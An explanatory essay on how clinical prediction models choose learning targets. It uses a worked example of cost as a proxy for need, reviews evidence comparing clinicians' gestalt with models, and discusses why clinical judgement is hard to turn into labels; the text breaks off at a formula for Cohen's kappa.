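# Choosing what clinical prediction models learn when clinicians' judgement is hard to measure

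## How a clinical prediction model is told what to predict

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate something about their health, usually as a probability. Diagnostic models estimate whether a condition is present now, and prognostic models estimate whether something will happen later. Doctors have used such models for decades. For example, the Framingham score estimates a person's risk of heart disease, and FRAX estimates the risk of a fracture from weak bones. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting standard for studies of these models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) count thousands of new models a year.

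A model can only learn to predict what a health system has recorded. Doctors and nurses often want to know something the record may have no field for, such as how sick a patient is, who would benefit from help, or who would have recovered.

A hospital might run an extra-care programme in which a nurse phones each enrolled patient every week, sorts out their medicines and chases up appointments. If five places are free and many more patients could use one, the hospital may want a model to pick out those who need a place most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes both such programmes and the models used to ration their places as common.

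### From records to a score

Developers usually build the model by supervised learning, in which a computer learns from past examples how to predict a known answer from known facts. They might take 50,000 patients from three years ago. For each patient they collect the inputs, which are whatever the record held on 1 January of that year: age, diagnoses, blood results, prescriptions, earlier admissions. They then pick one variable from the following twelve months for the model to predict, called the learning target. Its value for a single patient is that patient's label. If the target is "cost more than $20,000 during the year", a patient with bills of $31,000 has the label 1, and a patient with bills of $900 has the label 0.

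Training starts from a formula with many adjustable numbers. The computer runs each patient's inputs through the formula, compares the result with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the formula can turn a new patient's inputs into a score between 0 and 1. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the score estimates R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that the label Y is 1 for a patient whose inputs X have the values x. The procedure doesn't depend on what the label means, and would run just as well if the column of costs were replaced with a column of shoe sizes.

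To turn scores into decisions, the hospital has to set a threshold and offer places to the patients who score above it. When capacity determines the threshold, a hospital with five places sets it just below the fifth-highest score. In other cases, the threshold is chosen by weighing false positives against false negatives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for this choice, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every one on a malignant tumour.

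### Need, cost and places

The hospital cares about need. Need is a construct, which means that a decision depends on it but nobody can observe it directly. It is also vague, because the patients most likely to get worse without help may not be the ones who would benefit most from it. Cost is the learning target, and because it stands in for the construct, it is also a proxy outcome. The decision is who gets a place. People easily confuse the three in conversation, especially once somebody labels the model's output a "need score".

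*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the thing the decision-maker cares about and Y for its recorded proxy. Developers first let Y stand for Y*, which is the measurement step, and then the computer learns to predict Y from X, which is the prediction step. Developers can check the prediction step on data from patients they held back from training, but they can't check the measurement step this way because no dataset contains Y*. Every model includes a measurement step, even if its developers never thought about it. Developers who train a model on the cost column, for example, are assuming that cost measures need.

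Liu and colleagues see a practical reason for choosing cost and don't dismiss the choice as merely naive. Hospitals collect much of their data to support insurance billing, so they have plenty of billing data in a consistent format.

Developers have to choose a target before training starts, but they sometimes change it later. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in health care and education about how they arrive at targets, and found that they often improvised with what was available. One wanted to predict "health complications" in diabetes and began with a cardiovascular outcome. It proved hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to a measure of kidney function, which was closely related to laboratory values already among the inputs. The model was still meant to predict "health complications", but it now predicted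 kidney problems instead of cardiovascular ones. The project was a demonstration of a method, and the data scientist would have worried more about the switch in a model for clinical use. Each such change requires retraining the model on new labels.

With some recent models, users can wait until they want a prediction to choose its target. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the health-records company Epic that learns only to predict the next event in a patient's chart, from a database covering more than 300 million people. To get a forecast, the user has the model simulate the patient's future many times (60 in the tests on death) and calculates the share of simulations in which the event occurs. *EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that doesn't need simulations. The user supplies a medical code and a time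 window, and the model returns the probability that the code will appear in that window. With either model, the hospital would still have to choose a target that the record contains, which rules out need because it has no code.

### Four kinds of target

The hospital has four kinds of variable to choose from. A recorded event is something that happened to the patient and was entered in the data, such as a large bill or a return to hospital within 30 days. A clinician's action is something a doctor or nurse did, such as referring the patient to last year's programme. A clinician's stated rating is a judgement that somebody asked for and wrote down, such as a doctor's score from 1 to 10 for how much help the patient needs. A patient's own report is the patient's answer to a question, such as whether she can wash and dress without help.

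Recorded events seem the most solid of these, but they too depend on definitions and on someone having entered the data. Nagarathnam and colleagues count a patient as having new asthma once a diagnosis code appears at two outpatient visits or one urgent visit, and they warn that deaths at home may never reach the record. Their model also predicts clinicians' actions, including which drugs a doctor will order during a visit. For ratings, Collins and colleagues ask researchers to describe the raters' qualifications and demographic characteristics, which is reasonable because a rating depends partly on the rater. In orthopaedics, the guidelines *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* accept a threshold on a patient-reported measure as one way to define an outcome.

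### Grading the model

Suppose the hospital chooses cost above $20,000 as the outcome to predict, trains its model, and tests it on ten patients who were not in the training data. A year later, the hospital knows how much each patient's care cost. The table below can include a column for need only because the patients are invented.

| Patient | Situation | High need (construct) | High cost (label) | Model's score |
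|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heart failure, in and out of hospital | Yes | 1 | 0.95 |
| B | Arthritis, well controlled on an expensive drug | No | 1 | 0.85 |
| C | Several chronic illnesses, has stopped coming to clinic | Yes | 0 | 0.80 |
| D | Fit, booked for a hip replacement | No | 1 | 0.75 |
| E | Fit, booked for spinal surgery | No | 1 | 0.65 |
| F | Severe lung disease, lives two hours from the hospital | Yes | 0 | 0.35 |
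| G | Uncontrolled diabetes, puts off visits because of the bills | Yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| H | Failing kidneys, not yet diagnosed | Yes | 1 | 0.20 |
| I | Mild asthma | No | 0 | 0.15 |
| J | No known illness | No | 0 | 0.05 |

Developers would normally evaluate this model in three ways. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Five patients here had high costs and five did not, which makes 25 pairs. The model scores the high-cost patient higher in 20 of them. It wrongly ranks C above D, E and H, and F and G above H. So the AUROC is 20/25, or 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

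AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every score by 100 would not change it, but patient A's predicted chance of high costs would then be under 1%. That error would show up in the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and the rates at which the outcome occurs. The five highest scores in the table average 0.80, and four of those five patients had high costs. The five lowest average 0.20, and one of those five had high costs. On this rough check the model is well calibrated, though a real check would need far more than ten people. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91, but 23% more tumours proved malignant than its probabilities implied.

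The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Patient A adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and patient C, who was given a high probability but did not have the outcome, adds (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64. The ten squared differences sum to 1.70, so the Brier score is 0.17. A perfect model would score 0, and a model that predicted the average rate, here 0.5, for every patient would score 0.25.

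These are respectable results. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist in education who used an AUROC of 0.7 as the threshold for going ahead with a project, and this model would meet it. Van Calster and colleagues say no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because it does not reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. A more basic problem is that all three results come from comparing the scores with the cost column, and none uses the need column.

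### A perfect model that picks the wrong patients

With five places to fill, the hospital would enrol A, B, C, D and E. Only A and C are in high need.

Replacing the hospital's decent model with a perfect one would not help it reach more patients in high need. Suppose more data or a better algorithm produced a model that gives a score of 1 to every patient who will have high costs and 0 to everyone else. Its AUROC is 1, its Brier score is 0 and its calibration is perfect. It offers the places to A, B, D, E and H, but only A and H are in high need. The hospital still reaches two of the five patients it set out to help, fewer than the two and a half it would reach on average by drawing lots.

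Because this example includes a need column, we can also grade the scores against need. The original model has an AUROC of 0.60 for need. The perfect model has an AUROC of 0.40, counting ties as half, which is worse than guessing. Part of the original model's small advantage came from wrongly predicting high costs for C, who was very ill but stayed away from the clinic. Correcting that error improved the prediction of cost but took away C's place. The invented numbers exaggerate the usual conflict between cost and need, since sick people do tend to cost more. In a well-known 2019 study of a model of this type, Obermeyer and colleagues provided some evidence of how far cost and need diverge among real patients.

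While working on a model for a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues turned this kind of exercise into a general check, which they named the Oracle Test (*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making*). The test is to imagine an oracle that predicts the learning target without error, then identify which worries remain. Neither more data nor a better algorithm will fix those worries, because they are not about accuracy. In the hospital's case, the remaining worry is that B, D and E have places and C, F and G do not.

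The cost target lacks construct validity, which is how well a measured variable captures the construct it is meant to stand for. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, warns that the standard way of evaluating models can miss this flaw entirely, because any model that predicts the proxy well will pass a test against it. Reporting rules help a little. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to define the outcome, state its time horizon and explain why they chose it. This lets others dispute the choice, but researchers can comply even if their reason is poor.

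Judging the reason requires knowing how the variable comes about. In the interviews by Guerdan and colleagues, a health-care data scientist objected to using length of hospital stay to measure how ill someone is, since a patient might spend twelve hours in an emergency department because it was crowded or short of staff. No performance statistic would have revealed this. Likewise, for the hospital's ten patients, someone has to know that B's bills come from a drug that is working, and that C's are low because C has stopped coming.

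## What clinicians sense about patients and how well it predicts

A nurse who had met patient C would probably have known, without looking at any bills, that C was very ill. Clinicians form impressions like this all day, often from things that aren't in the record. If the impressions are accurate, a hospital might train a model on them, or at least check its model against them.

An emergency doctor describes one such impression in ACEP Now (2024), a magazine for the specialty. A triage nurse, who decides how soon each new arrival needs to see a doctor, asked the author to look at a young man. His vital signs were fine. He spoke Georgian and the nurse was still getting an interpreter, so she had little to go on except that he was bracing himself against the wall, holding his lower abdomen and grimacing. She couldn't say what was wrong, but she didn't want him to wait for hours.

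Clinical judgement, or gestalt, is a clinician's overall assessment of a patient, formed without a fixed rule. Some of it is conscious reasoning, and some is a quick gut feeling that the clinician can't fully explain. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) says that surgeons may combine a patient's age and other illnesses with an impression from the end of the bed and their confidence in the theatre team. The weight they give each depends on their experience, personality and even mood.

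Applying a guideline is different, because anyone who enters the same facts gets the same answer. Under a triage rule based only on vital signs, the young man would have waited. The nurse also had not made a formal diagnosis, which names a condition and usually rests on stated criteria. A treatment preference also differs, since it depends on what people want as well as what they expect. Two surgeons may both put a patient's risk of dying at 10% and still disagree about whether to operate.

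### Forecasts from the bedside

Researchers can test impressions like the nurse's by asking clinicians for a forecast, recording it and comparing it with the outcome. Doctors did well in one such test on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Knack, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis*, studied critically ill patients in an American emergency department, excluding those who had injuries, had been transferred or had an obvious diagnosis. Fifteen minutes after each patient arrived, a doctor rated the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100. The study included 59 senior doctors and 2,484 encounters, and 275 patients (11%) had sepsis among their discharge diagnoses.

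The doctors' ratings had an AUROC of 0.90. Four standard screening scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs and test results, had AUROCs of 0.66 or 0.67. A machine-learning model that the researchers built from the same hospital's data reached 0.84. The results were not meaningfully different at 60 minutes, when more data had come in.

Morgenstern (2024), in *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*, believes the result but lists several reasons for caution, and admits to a long-standing dislike of sepsis scores. At 15 minutes, the charts had enough data to calculate one of the four scores in full for only 2% of patients, and another for 7%. Asking doctors about sepsis may also have prompted them to consider it. The outcome was a sepsis code on the discharge record, which some patients may have received because they developed sepsis days later. Doctors had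 rated sepsis unlikely in ten patients who later got the code, but all ten had received antibiotics in the emergency department, so it is unclear whether the doctors missed these cases.

Morgenstern suspects that the late cases made the doctors look worse than they were. The doctors could also have looked better than they were, because a doctor who suspects sepsis will treat it and mention it in the notes, which may make a sepsis code more likely at discharge. If so, the ratings partly predicted the doctors' own influence on the record.

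Doctors and nurses have a harder time forecasting death over a year. Many of them use the "surprise question", which asks whether they would be surprised if the patient died within the next year. Clinicians tend to overestimate survival, and the question is meant to correct for this by asking whether death is possible rather than likely. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, pooled 56 groups of patients, totalling 68,829 people. Clinicians had answered "no, I would not be surprised" for 69% of the patients who died (the sensitivity) and "yes, I would" for 69% of those who survived (the specificity). Death followed 40% of the "no" answers, and 89% of the patients given a "yes" survived.

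The studies behind these averages had very different results. At a Dutch cancer clinic, doctors would not have been surprised by 103 of the 118 deaths that occurred within a year. In an American study of hospital patients with lung disease, staff anticipated only 2 of the 16 deaths that occurred within 30 days. Gupta and colleagues found that the question generally worked better where deaths were common and the respondents were experienced.

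The accuracy figures also depend on treating death within a year as the outcome that matters. The question's original purpose was to find people who might need extra support near the end of life. If a patient lives for fourteen months after a "not surprised" answer, the answer counts as an error, even if the patient welcomed the support. Death within a year is a proxy for needing support, much as cost was a proxy for the hospital with five places.

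### What judgement adds to the record

A clinician's accurate forecast may still be of little use to a model if it reflects only facts already in the chart. To find out whether clinicians' judgement adds information beyond the chart, researchers have to compare patients whose charts are similar.

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, came close to doing this with 3,890 children who saw a doctor in Flanders for a sudden illness. At the end of each visit, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of whether the illness seemed serious from the history and examination, and also whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why.

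The doctors' clinical impression was reassuring for 3,369 of the children, but six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had a gut feeling about two of those six (33%) and 44 of the other 3,363 (1.3%). The likelihood ratio was 25.5, so a gut feeling was about 25 times as common among the children who turned out to be seriously ill. The chance of serious infection was about 0.2% across all 3,369 children and about 4% among those the doctors had a gut feeling about. The likelihood ratio is very uncertain because there were only six cases (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 82).

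Much of the doctors' gut feeling seems to have come from the parents. When parents said that this illness was different from earlier ones, the odds that the doctor had a gut feeling were about 36 times higher. Drowsiness, unusual breathing, weight loss and convulsions also contributed. But everything the doctors had written down accounted for only about a third of the variation in their gut feelings.

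A larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), suggests the opposite. It followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections, assessed by 518 doctors and nurses. The clinicians reported a gut feeling about 20% of the children. Of these, 1.8% were admitted to hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the rest. But the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age and signs such as wheezing and recession (skin drawing in around the ribs with each breath). The odds ratio, for which 1 means no association, fell from 2.47 to 1.11.

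The feeling was still strongly associated with treatment. After similar adjustments, children who prompted it had nearly six times the odds of getting antibiotics and more than twelve times the odds of a same-day referral to hospital. Turnbull and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may be overvaluing a feeling that is an unconscious reaction to visible signs.

The two studies may have measured different things. The English clinicians reported a gut feeling for one child in five, often a child who was clearly unwell, while the Flemish analysis examined feelings that contradicted the clinical assessment. When Turnbull and colleagues used the narrower definition, they found no association with hospital admission, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.38 to 4.13) was too wide to rule one out. Among feverish children in an emergency department, *Value of parental concern and clinician's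 gut feeling* likewise found that neither a doctor's sense of alarm nor the parents' concern significantly predicted serious bacterial infection. A doctor's sense of reassurance did help to rule it out.

The English result also depended on an unusually detailed record. Turnbull and colleagues could adjust for wheezing and recession because clinicians had looked for both and entered them on a research form. In a routine record without those details, the gut feeling might have been the only trace of them. Judgement that adds nothing to one dataset may therefore add something to a less detailed one.

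### Worried nurses and a model on the ward

Hospitals already act on some of these feelings. Many early warning systems, which tell ward staff when to call for help, include a nurse's worry as a reason to call even if the patient's measurements look normal. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Nurses Worry* that it is not always clear what counts as worry. A systematic review, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, grouped 37 signs underlying worry into ten indicators and found that nurses frequently described being worried before the vital signs changed. However, the studies in the review were retrospective. Researchers who start with patients who got worse and then search the notes will find worries that came true more easily than those that didn't.

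Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, avoided that problem by recording the worries in advance. Nurses on two medical and two surgical units scored each patient's potential to deteriorate on a five-point scale at the start of every shift, and again if their concern grew. Their worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. However, there were only 169 events in 31,159 patient-shifts, about one in every 184, so even a good warning sign would produce many false alarms. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, later combined measures of nurses' concern with clinical data in a prediction model.

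Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, tested whether clinicians and a model identify the same patients as at risk. They trained a neural network on 22,361 stays on the general medicine wards of a Toronto hospital, using vital signs, laboratory results and a few facts such as age and housing status. Then, on weekdays for four months in 2019, a research assistant asked the wards' doctors and nurses which of their own patients were likely to die or need intensive care before leaving hospital. The clinicians, who did not see the model's output, made 3,374 predictions covering 960 stays. The patient died or went to intensive care in 61 of those stays.

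For each stay, the researchers picked one clinician's prediction at random and compared it with the model's highest score from the previous 48 hours. They repeated the draw 500 times, and the table gives the typical result.

| Who considered the patient high-risk | Number of predictions | Died or went to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Both the clinician and the model | 11 | 60% |
| Only the model | 23 | 35% |
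| Only the clinician | 54 | 27% |
| Neither | 872 | 4% |

Of the patients whom only the clinicians flagged as high-risk, 27% died or went to intensive care, a higher share than among the 872 whom neither the clinicians nor the model flagged. The clinicians therefore knew something that the model lacked. The same reasoning shows that the model detected risks the clinicians missed. On their own, clinicians identified about a third of the patients who deteriorated, and the model about a quarter. Counting a patient as high-risk if either flagged them raised the share to 49%, and one alarm in three was still correct.

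The model's AUROC was 0.77 and the clinicians' was 0.64, but this exaggerates the gap because the model gave each patient a graded score, while the clinicians could only answer yes or no. AUROC gives half credit when two patients being compared have the same score, which happens often with yes-or-no answers. On the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, the two were nearly equal at 0.32 and 0.33. The model was better at predicting transfers to intensive care, and the clinicians were better at predicting deaths.

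Verma and colleagues collected no predictions at night or on weekends, when staffing may be thinner and clinicians may be less accurate. Verma and three co-authors had co-invented a similar warning system, which a start-up acquired.

### Where clinicians do no better than a formula

Doctors' forecasts after a stroke give less support to the idea that seeing the patient adds useful information. In *Comparison of Statistical and Clinical Predictions of Functional Outcome after Ischemic Stroke* (Thompson, Murray and colleagues, 2014), 18 doctors in Edinburgh predicted how disabled each of 931 patients would be six months later, on a scale from 0 (fully recovered) to 6 (dead). They predicted the exact level for 33% of patients. They correctly identified 44% of the patients who ended up dead or dependent on others, and 96% of those who ended up alive and independent.

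Five published formulas did about as well as the doctors, with sensitivities of 38% to 45% at the doctors' level of specificity. The formulas used facts such as age, the severity of the stroke and whether the patient could walk, which the doctors had noted on a standard form. The doctors' overall impression had no measurable advantage over a weighted sum of these facts. This fits a long record of comparisons between experts and formulas in many fields.

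Results for surgeons are similar. Yang and colleagues reviewed 34 studies with 33,657 patients and found that surgeons were good at ranking patients by their risk of dying soon after an operation, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.90. In every study that compared surgeons with scoring tools, at least one tool ranked patients better. Where tools did better, their AUROCs were only 0.05 higher on average, and some had an unfair advantage because their developers had tested them on the same patients used to build them. For complications other than death, no study found a statistically significant difference between surgeons and tools.

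Five of the studies combined surgeons' predictions with a tool's. On average, the combination had an AUROC 0.07 above the surgeons' and 0.04 above the tool's. This agrees with the Toronto result, but most of the gains were small, and one team had tuned its combined model on the patients it used for testing. Surgeons may also predict better with feedback. In one study, their AUROC for complications rose from 0.78 to 0.90 after they learned how their earlier patients had fared.

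Very little of this research involves recent AI. Yang and colleagues, who searched up to June 2025, found only two studies with AI tools. One tool did slightly better than surgeons, and the other did worse in a test with a single surgeon and 25 patients. The Toronto model was trained on records ending in 2018, and the sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, a much older technique. These results can't show how clinicians would compare with a model trained on hundreds of millions of charts.

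### The same forecast, right or wrong

Yang and colleagues had planned to pool their 34 studies statistically, but gave up because the studies differed too much. Some investigators asked surgeons for the percentage risk of a complication, while others asked how frail the patient was, how difficult the operation had been or how frustrated the surgeon felt. The answer formats also differed, with some surgeons answering yes or no and others marking a point on a line.

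A question about the risk of death is ambiguous if it doesn't specify a period. In an American study of 5,099 heart and chest surgery patients, surgeons estimated this risk without being told what period to consider. Their average estimate was 1.64 times the actual death rate at 30 days, 0.76 times the rate at one year and 0.29 times the rate at five years. On average, the estimates were therefore too high for 30 days and too low for one or five years. Verma and colleagues noted a similar problem in their own study, where each doctor or nurse may have had a different idea of what "likely" meant.

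These errors are hard to correct for because they don't all run in one direction. Thompson's stroke doctors were too optimistic for 61% of inpatients. Staff in a Belgian intensive care unit were too pessimistic. Across 602 admissions, they put the average risk of dying in the unit at 15.1%, but the true rate was 8.5% (Depauw, Bogaert and colleagues, 2022, *PREMIUMS*). Forecasts also differ depending on who makes them. In *The simple observational critical care studies*, a student, a nurse and a physician in a Dutch intensive care unit each made a forecast within three hours of a patient's admission. The students expected 11% of patients to die in hospital, the nurses 15% and the physicians 17%.

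Some comparisons also leave out the information that is supposed to make judgement valuable. In *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, four doctors predicted deaths among 100 sepsis patients from a simulated electronic record, without meeting any of them, so the study measured how well doctors predict death from charts. A doctor with only the young Georgian man's chart would have seen normal vital signs and nothing about the hand on the wall.

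### Judgements with no outcome to check

All these studies test judgement against something recorded later, such as a death, a diagnosis code or a transfer to intensive care. The triage nurse judged that the young man should not wait. Because he didn't wait, a researcher can't know what would have happened if he had, and so can't mark the judgement right or wrong. A ward nurse whose worry brings a doctor in time may prevent the event that would have shown the worry was justified, and the study will then count the worry as a false alarm.

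The evidence gives the hospital with five places some reason to ask clinicians what they think, since they can often tell who is in danger, sometimes when a model can't. But the hospital wants to know who most needs a weekly call from a nurse. Clinicians may be just as good at judging that, or much worse, and a study that measures only deaths and transfers can't show which.

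## Why clinical judgement is hard to turn into labels

The hospital could ask each nurse to rate how much each patient needs a weekly call, and developers could train a model on the ratings instead of on bills. The case against this plan has five premises. Clinicians know more than they can state. Much of what they notice never reaches the record. A question like "how is this patient doing?" covers several things, including some that only the patient can weigh. A clinician's answer mixes a forecast with a plan to act. Finally, experts disagree, and nobody has a set of correct answers to check them against. All five are at least partly true, but most of them make labelling harder rather than impossible.

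### Knowing more than you can say

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of a disease, but has to practise at the bedside before the list is useful. In what Polanyi called tacit knowing, we recognise a whole by relying on details we aren't attending to, so we often can't say afterwards what those details were.

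The mathematician Stuart Dreyfus and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, described how people reach this point in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980). They wrote that beginners follow rules about features anyone can recognise, while experts respond to whole situations without consulting rules. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) describes a test in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, had to add up numbers he heard about once a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. One chess player is weak evidence about doctors, though, and much of the model rests on pilots, musicians and others describing their own experience.

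The best objection is that supervised learning requires only the nurse's answer, not her reasons. Polanyi's own example of the British police supports this. Witnesses can rarely describe a face well enough to distinguish it from millions of others, but they can show what they know by choosing. The police gave them a file of 550 slides showing different eyes, lips and chins, and asked them to pick the closest. A witness who failed to recognise a photograph might still pick the man out of an identity parade.

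Doctors' ratings can also be regular enough for a simple formula to reproduce. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, general practitioners (GPs) in Ireland judged cases of chronic low back pain. Researchers fitted a weighted sum of cues, such as pain and mobility, to each GP's ratings. On average, the sums accounted for 78% of the variation in a GP's severity ratings and 71% in their ratings of future disability. The protocol for *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* points out that such a formula can predict a doctor's judgements accurately without showing what the doctor was thinking. However, this method usually relies on written cases built from a fixed set of cues, so the formula has all the information the doctor had, which it would not have at a real bedside.

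*Clinical judgement, expertise and skilled coping* (Thornton, 2010) sets out a further argument from Hubert Dreyfus. To write rules for picking a red square out of a group of shapes, you might say that a square has four sides, but then you need a rule for finding a side, and another for finding the points along it. Eventually a person has to apply a rule without another rule for how to apply it. This is a serious problem for anyone writing down an expert's rules by hand, as the builders of early medical programs did. It matters less for supervised learning, which needs no hand-written rules, but it still means that no instruction manual for labellers can settle every case.

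Thornton accepts the argument but rejects Dreyfus's further claim that skilled responses involve no concepts. If that were true, he argues, it would be hard to see how a doctor's medical knowledge could inform her skill. He thinks a doctor can apply a concept to the patient in front of her even if she can't define it in general terms. For example, she may be able to point to what is wrong with this patient's breathing, so a labelling team could collect at least some reasons along with the ratings.

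Other philosophers dispute the idea. According to an unsympathetic review, the book *Tacit Knowledge* argues that Polanyi's position is contradictory because knowledge that nobody can articulate is not knowledge. Developers need to know whether the ratings are consistent and whether they predict anything, and they can test both without settling that question.

### What never reaches the record

According to *Basing intubation of acutely hypoxemic patients on physiologic principles*, an article about when to put patients on a breathing machine, an experienced doctor will assess a patient very differently at the bedside than when hearing about the patient by telephone from a junior colleague. Like the doctor on the telephone, a model that has only the chart can't observe the patient directly.

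Information about a patient can be lost before or while it is recorded. Cabitza, Ciucci and Rasoini (2017) collect examples in *A giant with feet of clay*. In one study of angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart), cardiologists recorded no angina for about a quarter of the patients who said they had it every day or every week. In another study, three professional coders used the same instructions to translate the same research forms into standard medical terms, and all three chose the same core concept only 33% of the time. Official coding guidelines have also directed hospitals to code a diagnosis that was only "probable" or "suspected" at discharge as if it were established, which removes the doctor's doubt from the data.

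A clinician's rating can preserve some of the information the record loses, but the model may be unable to use it. Suppose the triage nurse rates the young Georgian man as urgent, but the model's inputs include only vital signs. If nurses rated a hundred other patients in the training data with similar vital signs as not urgent, the model will learn to rate him as not urgent too, and the nurse's correct label will look like a mistake.

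This premise was stronger when models had little data beyond codes and test results. Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, describes foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many tasks) taking in scans and free-text notes as well as the structured record. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) mentions a diagnostic agent that talked with patients before their primary care visits, so a system can receive a patient's words before a doctor has summarised them. In principle, a camera in the waiting area could record the young man's grimace.

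A language model that reads notes can recover only what somebody wrote, and the notes may conflict. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), clinicians discussed Libretto, a tool that uses a language model to extract data from patients' notes. When two notes gave different values, they would decide which to trust based on the type of note, its date, or whether the result came from their own hospital, but they acknowledged that other clinicians and projects might settle such conflicts differently. They were also unsure how to tell whether the tool was accurate enough, because they had no existing set of correct answers. Richer data therefore helps with a prediction model's inputs, but somebody still has to decide which label is right.

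### Several questions in one

When the Irish GPs rated how severe a case was, they gave more weight to mobility and current pain than when they rated the risk of future disability. For future disability, they gave more weight to the patient's motivation. The question "How is this patient doing?" could refer to either judgement. A patient in severe pain who is determined to get moving again might be rated as a severe case but at low risk of future disability.

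How well a patient is doing also depends on what that patient cares about. Suppose one patient can walk but is in constant pain, while another is comfortable but can't leave bed. A doctor can measure the pain and the walking distance, but she can't determine from those measurements which patient is better off, and the two patients might well disagree about it themselves.

People often combine unlike things into a single judgement, and the GPs did so fairly consistently, but this doesn't show that they gave each thing the right weight. A doctor who always puts mobility before pain will give very consistent labels, and a model could learn them well, even if her patients would choose the opposite. A hospital can reduce this problem by asking both patients and staff about pain, mobility and mood separately, which gives it several good labels per patient. But a hospital with five places has to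 put its patients in a single order, so it must decide how much each label counts.

### A forecast and a plan at once

Dreyfus gives the example of driving into a bend on a wet road. A proficient driver feels that she is going too fast and then decides what to do about it. An expert lifts her foot off the accelerator without first deciding to. In the original report by Dreyfus and his brother, each situation "immediately dictates an intuitively appropriate action" for the expert. If clinical expertise works like this, a doctor who thinks a patient is "heading for intensive care" may be making a prediction, forming an intention, or both.

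Risk labels are ambiguous when they don't specify whether the clinician assumed the patient would be treated. Suppose two doctors see the same patient with pneumonia. One rates the risk of death as low because he assumes the patient will get the antibiotics he is about to prescribe. The other rates it as high because she is considering what the infection would do if untreated. They agree about the patient, but a model would receive contradictory labels.

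A more precise question can remove much of this ambiguity. The GPs' weights changed with the question, so they could evidently tell the present from the future. Questions can also specify the treatment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used experts' estimates of a patient's chance of waking up if life support had continued.

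Asking a doctor to separate her forecast from her plan might make the forecast worse. Polanyi thought that attending to the parts of a skill could paralyse the performance, and expert pilots told the Dreyfus brothers that they flew worse when they suddenly reflected on what they were doing. Pilots' recollections can't settle whether doctors' forecasts would suffer too, but a hospital could test this by comparing forecasts from doctors who answer a combined question with forecasts from doctors who answer two separate ones.

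### Disagreement without an answer key

If a doctor predicts that a patient will die within a month, the hospital can later check whether the prediction was right. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* points out that for tasks with no recorded outcome, experts have to supply the ground truth, the best available standard of what is correct. If the experts disagree, that standard depends on which experts the developers asked.

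Experts often disagree, even about things that seem visible. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study in which three radiologists looked for leftover stone fragments on abdominal X-rays and differed in 52% of the reports. When a radiologist reread the same films, the second reading differed from the first 24% of the time.

Percentages like these are hard to interpret, because people who use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. Suppose two doctors each call 80 of 100 patients stable and 20 unstable. If they assigned those labels at random, both would say "stable" for 64% of patients (0.8 × 0.8) and both would say "unstable" for 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

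κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

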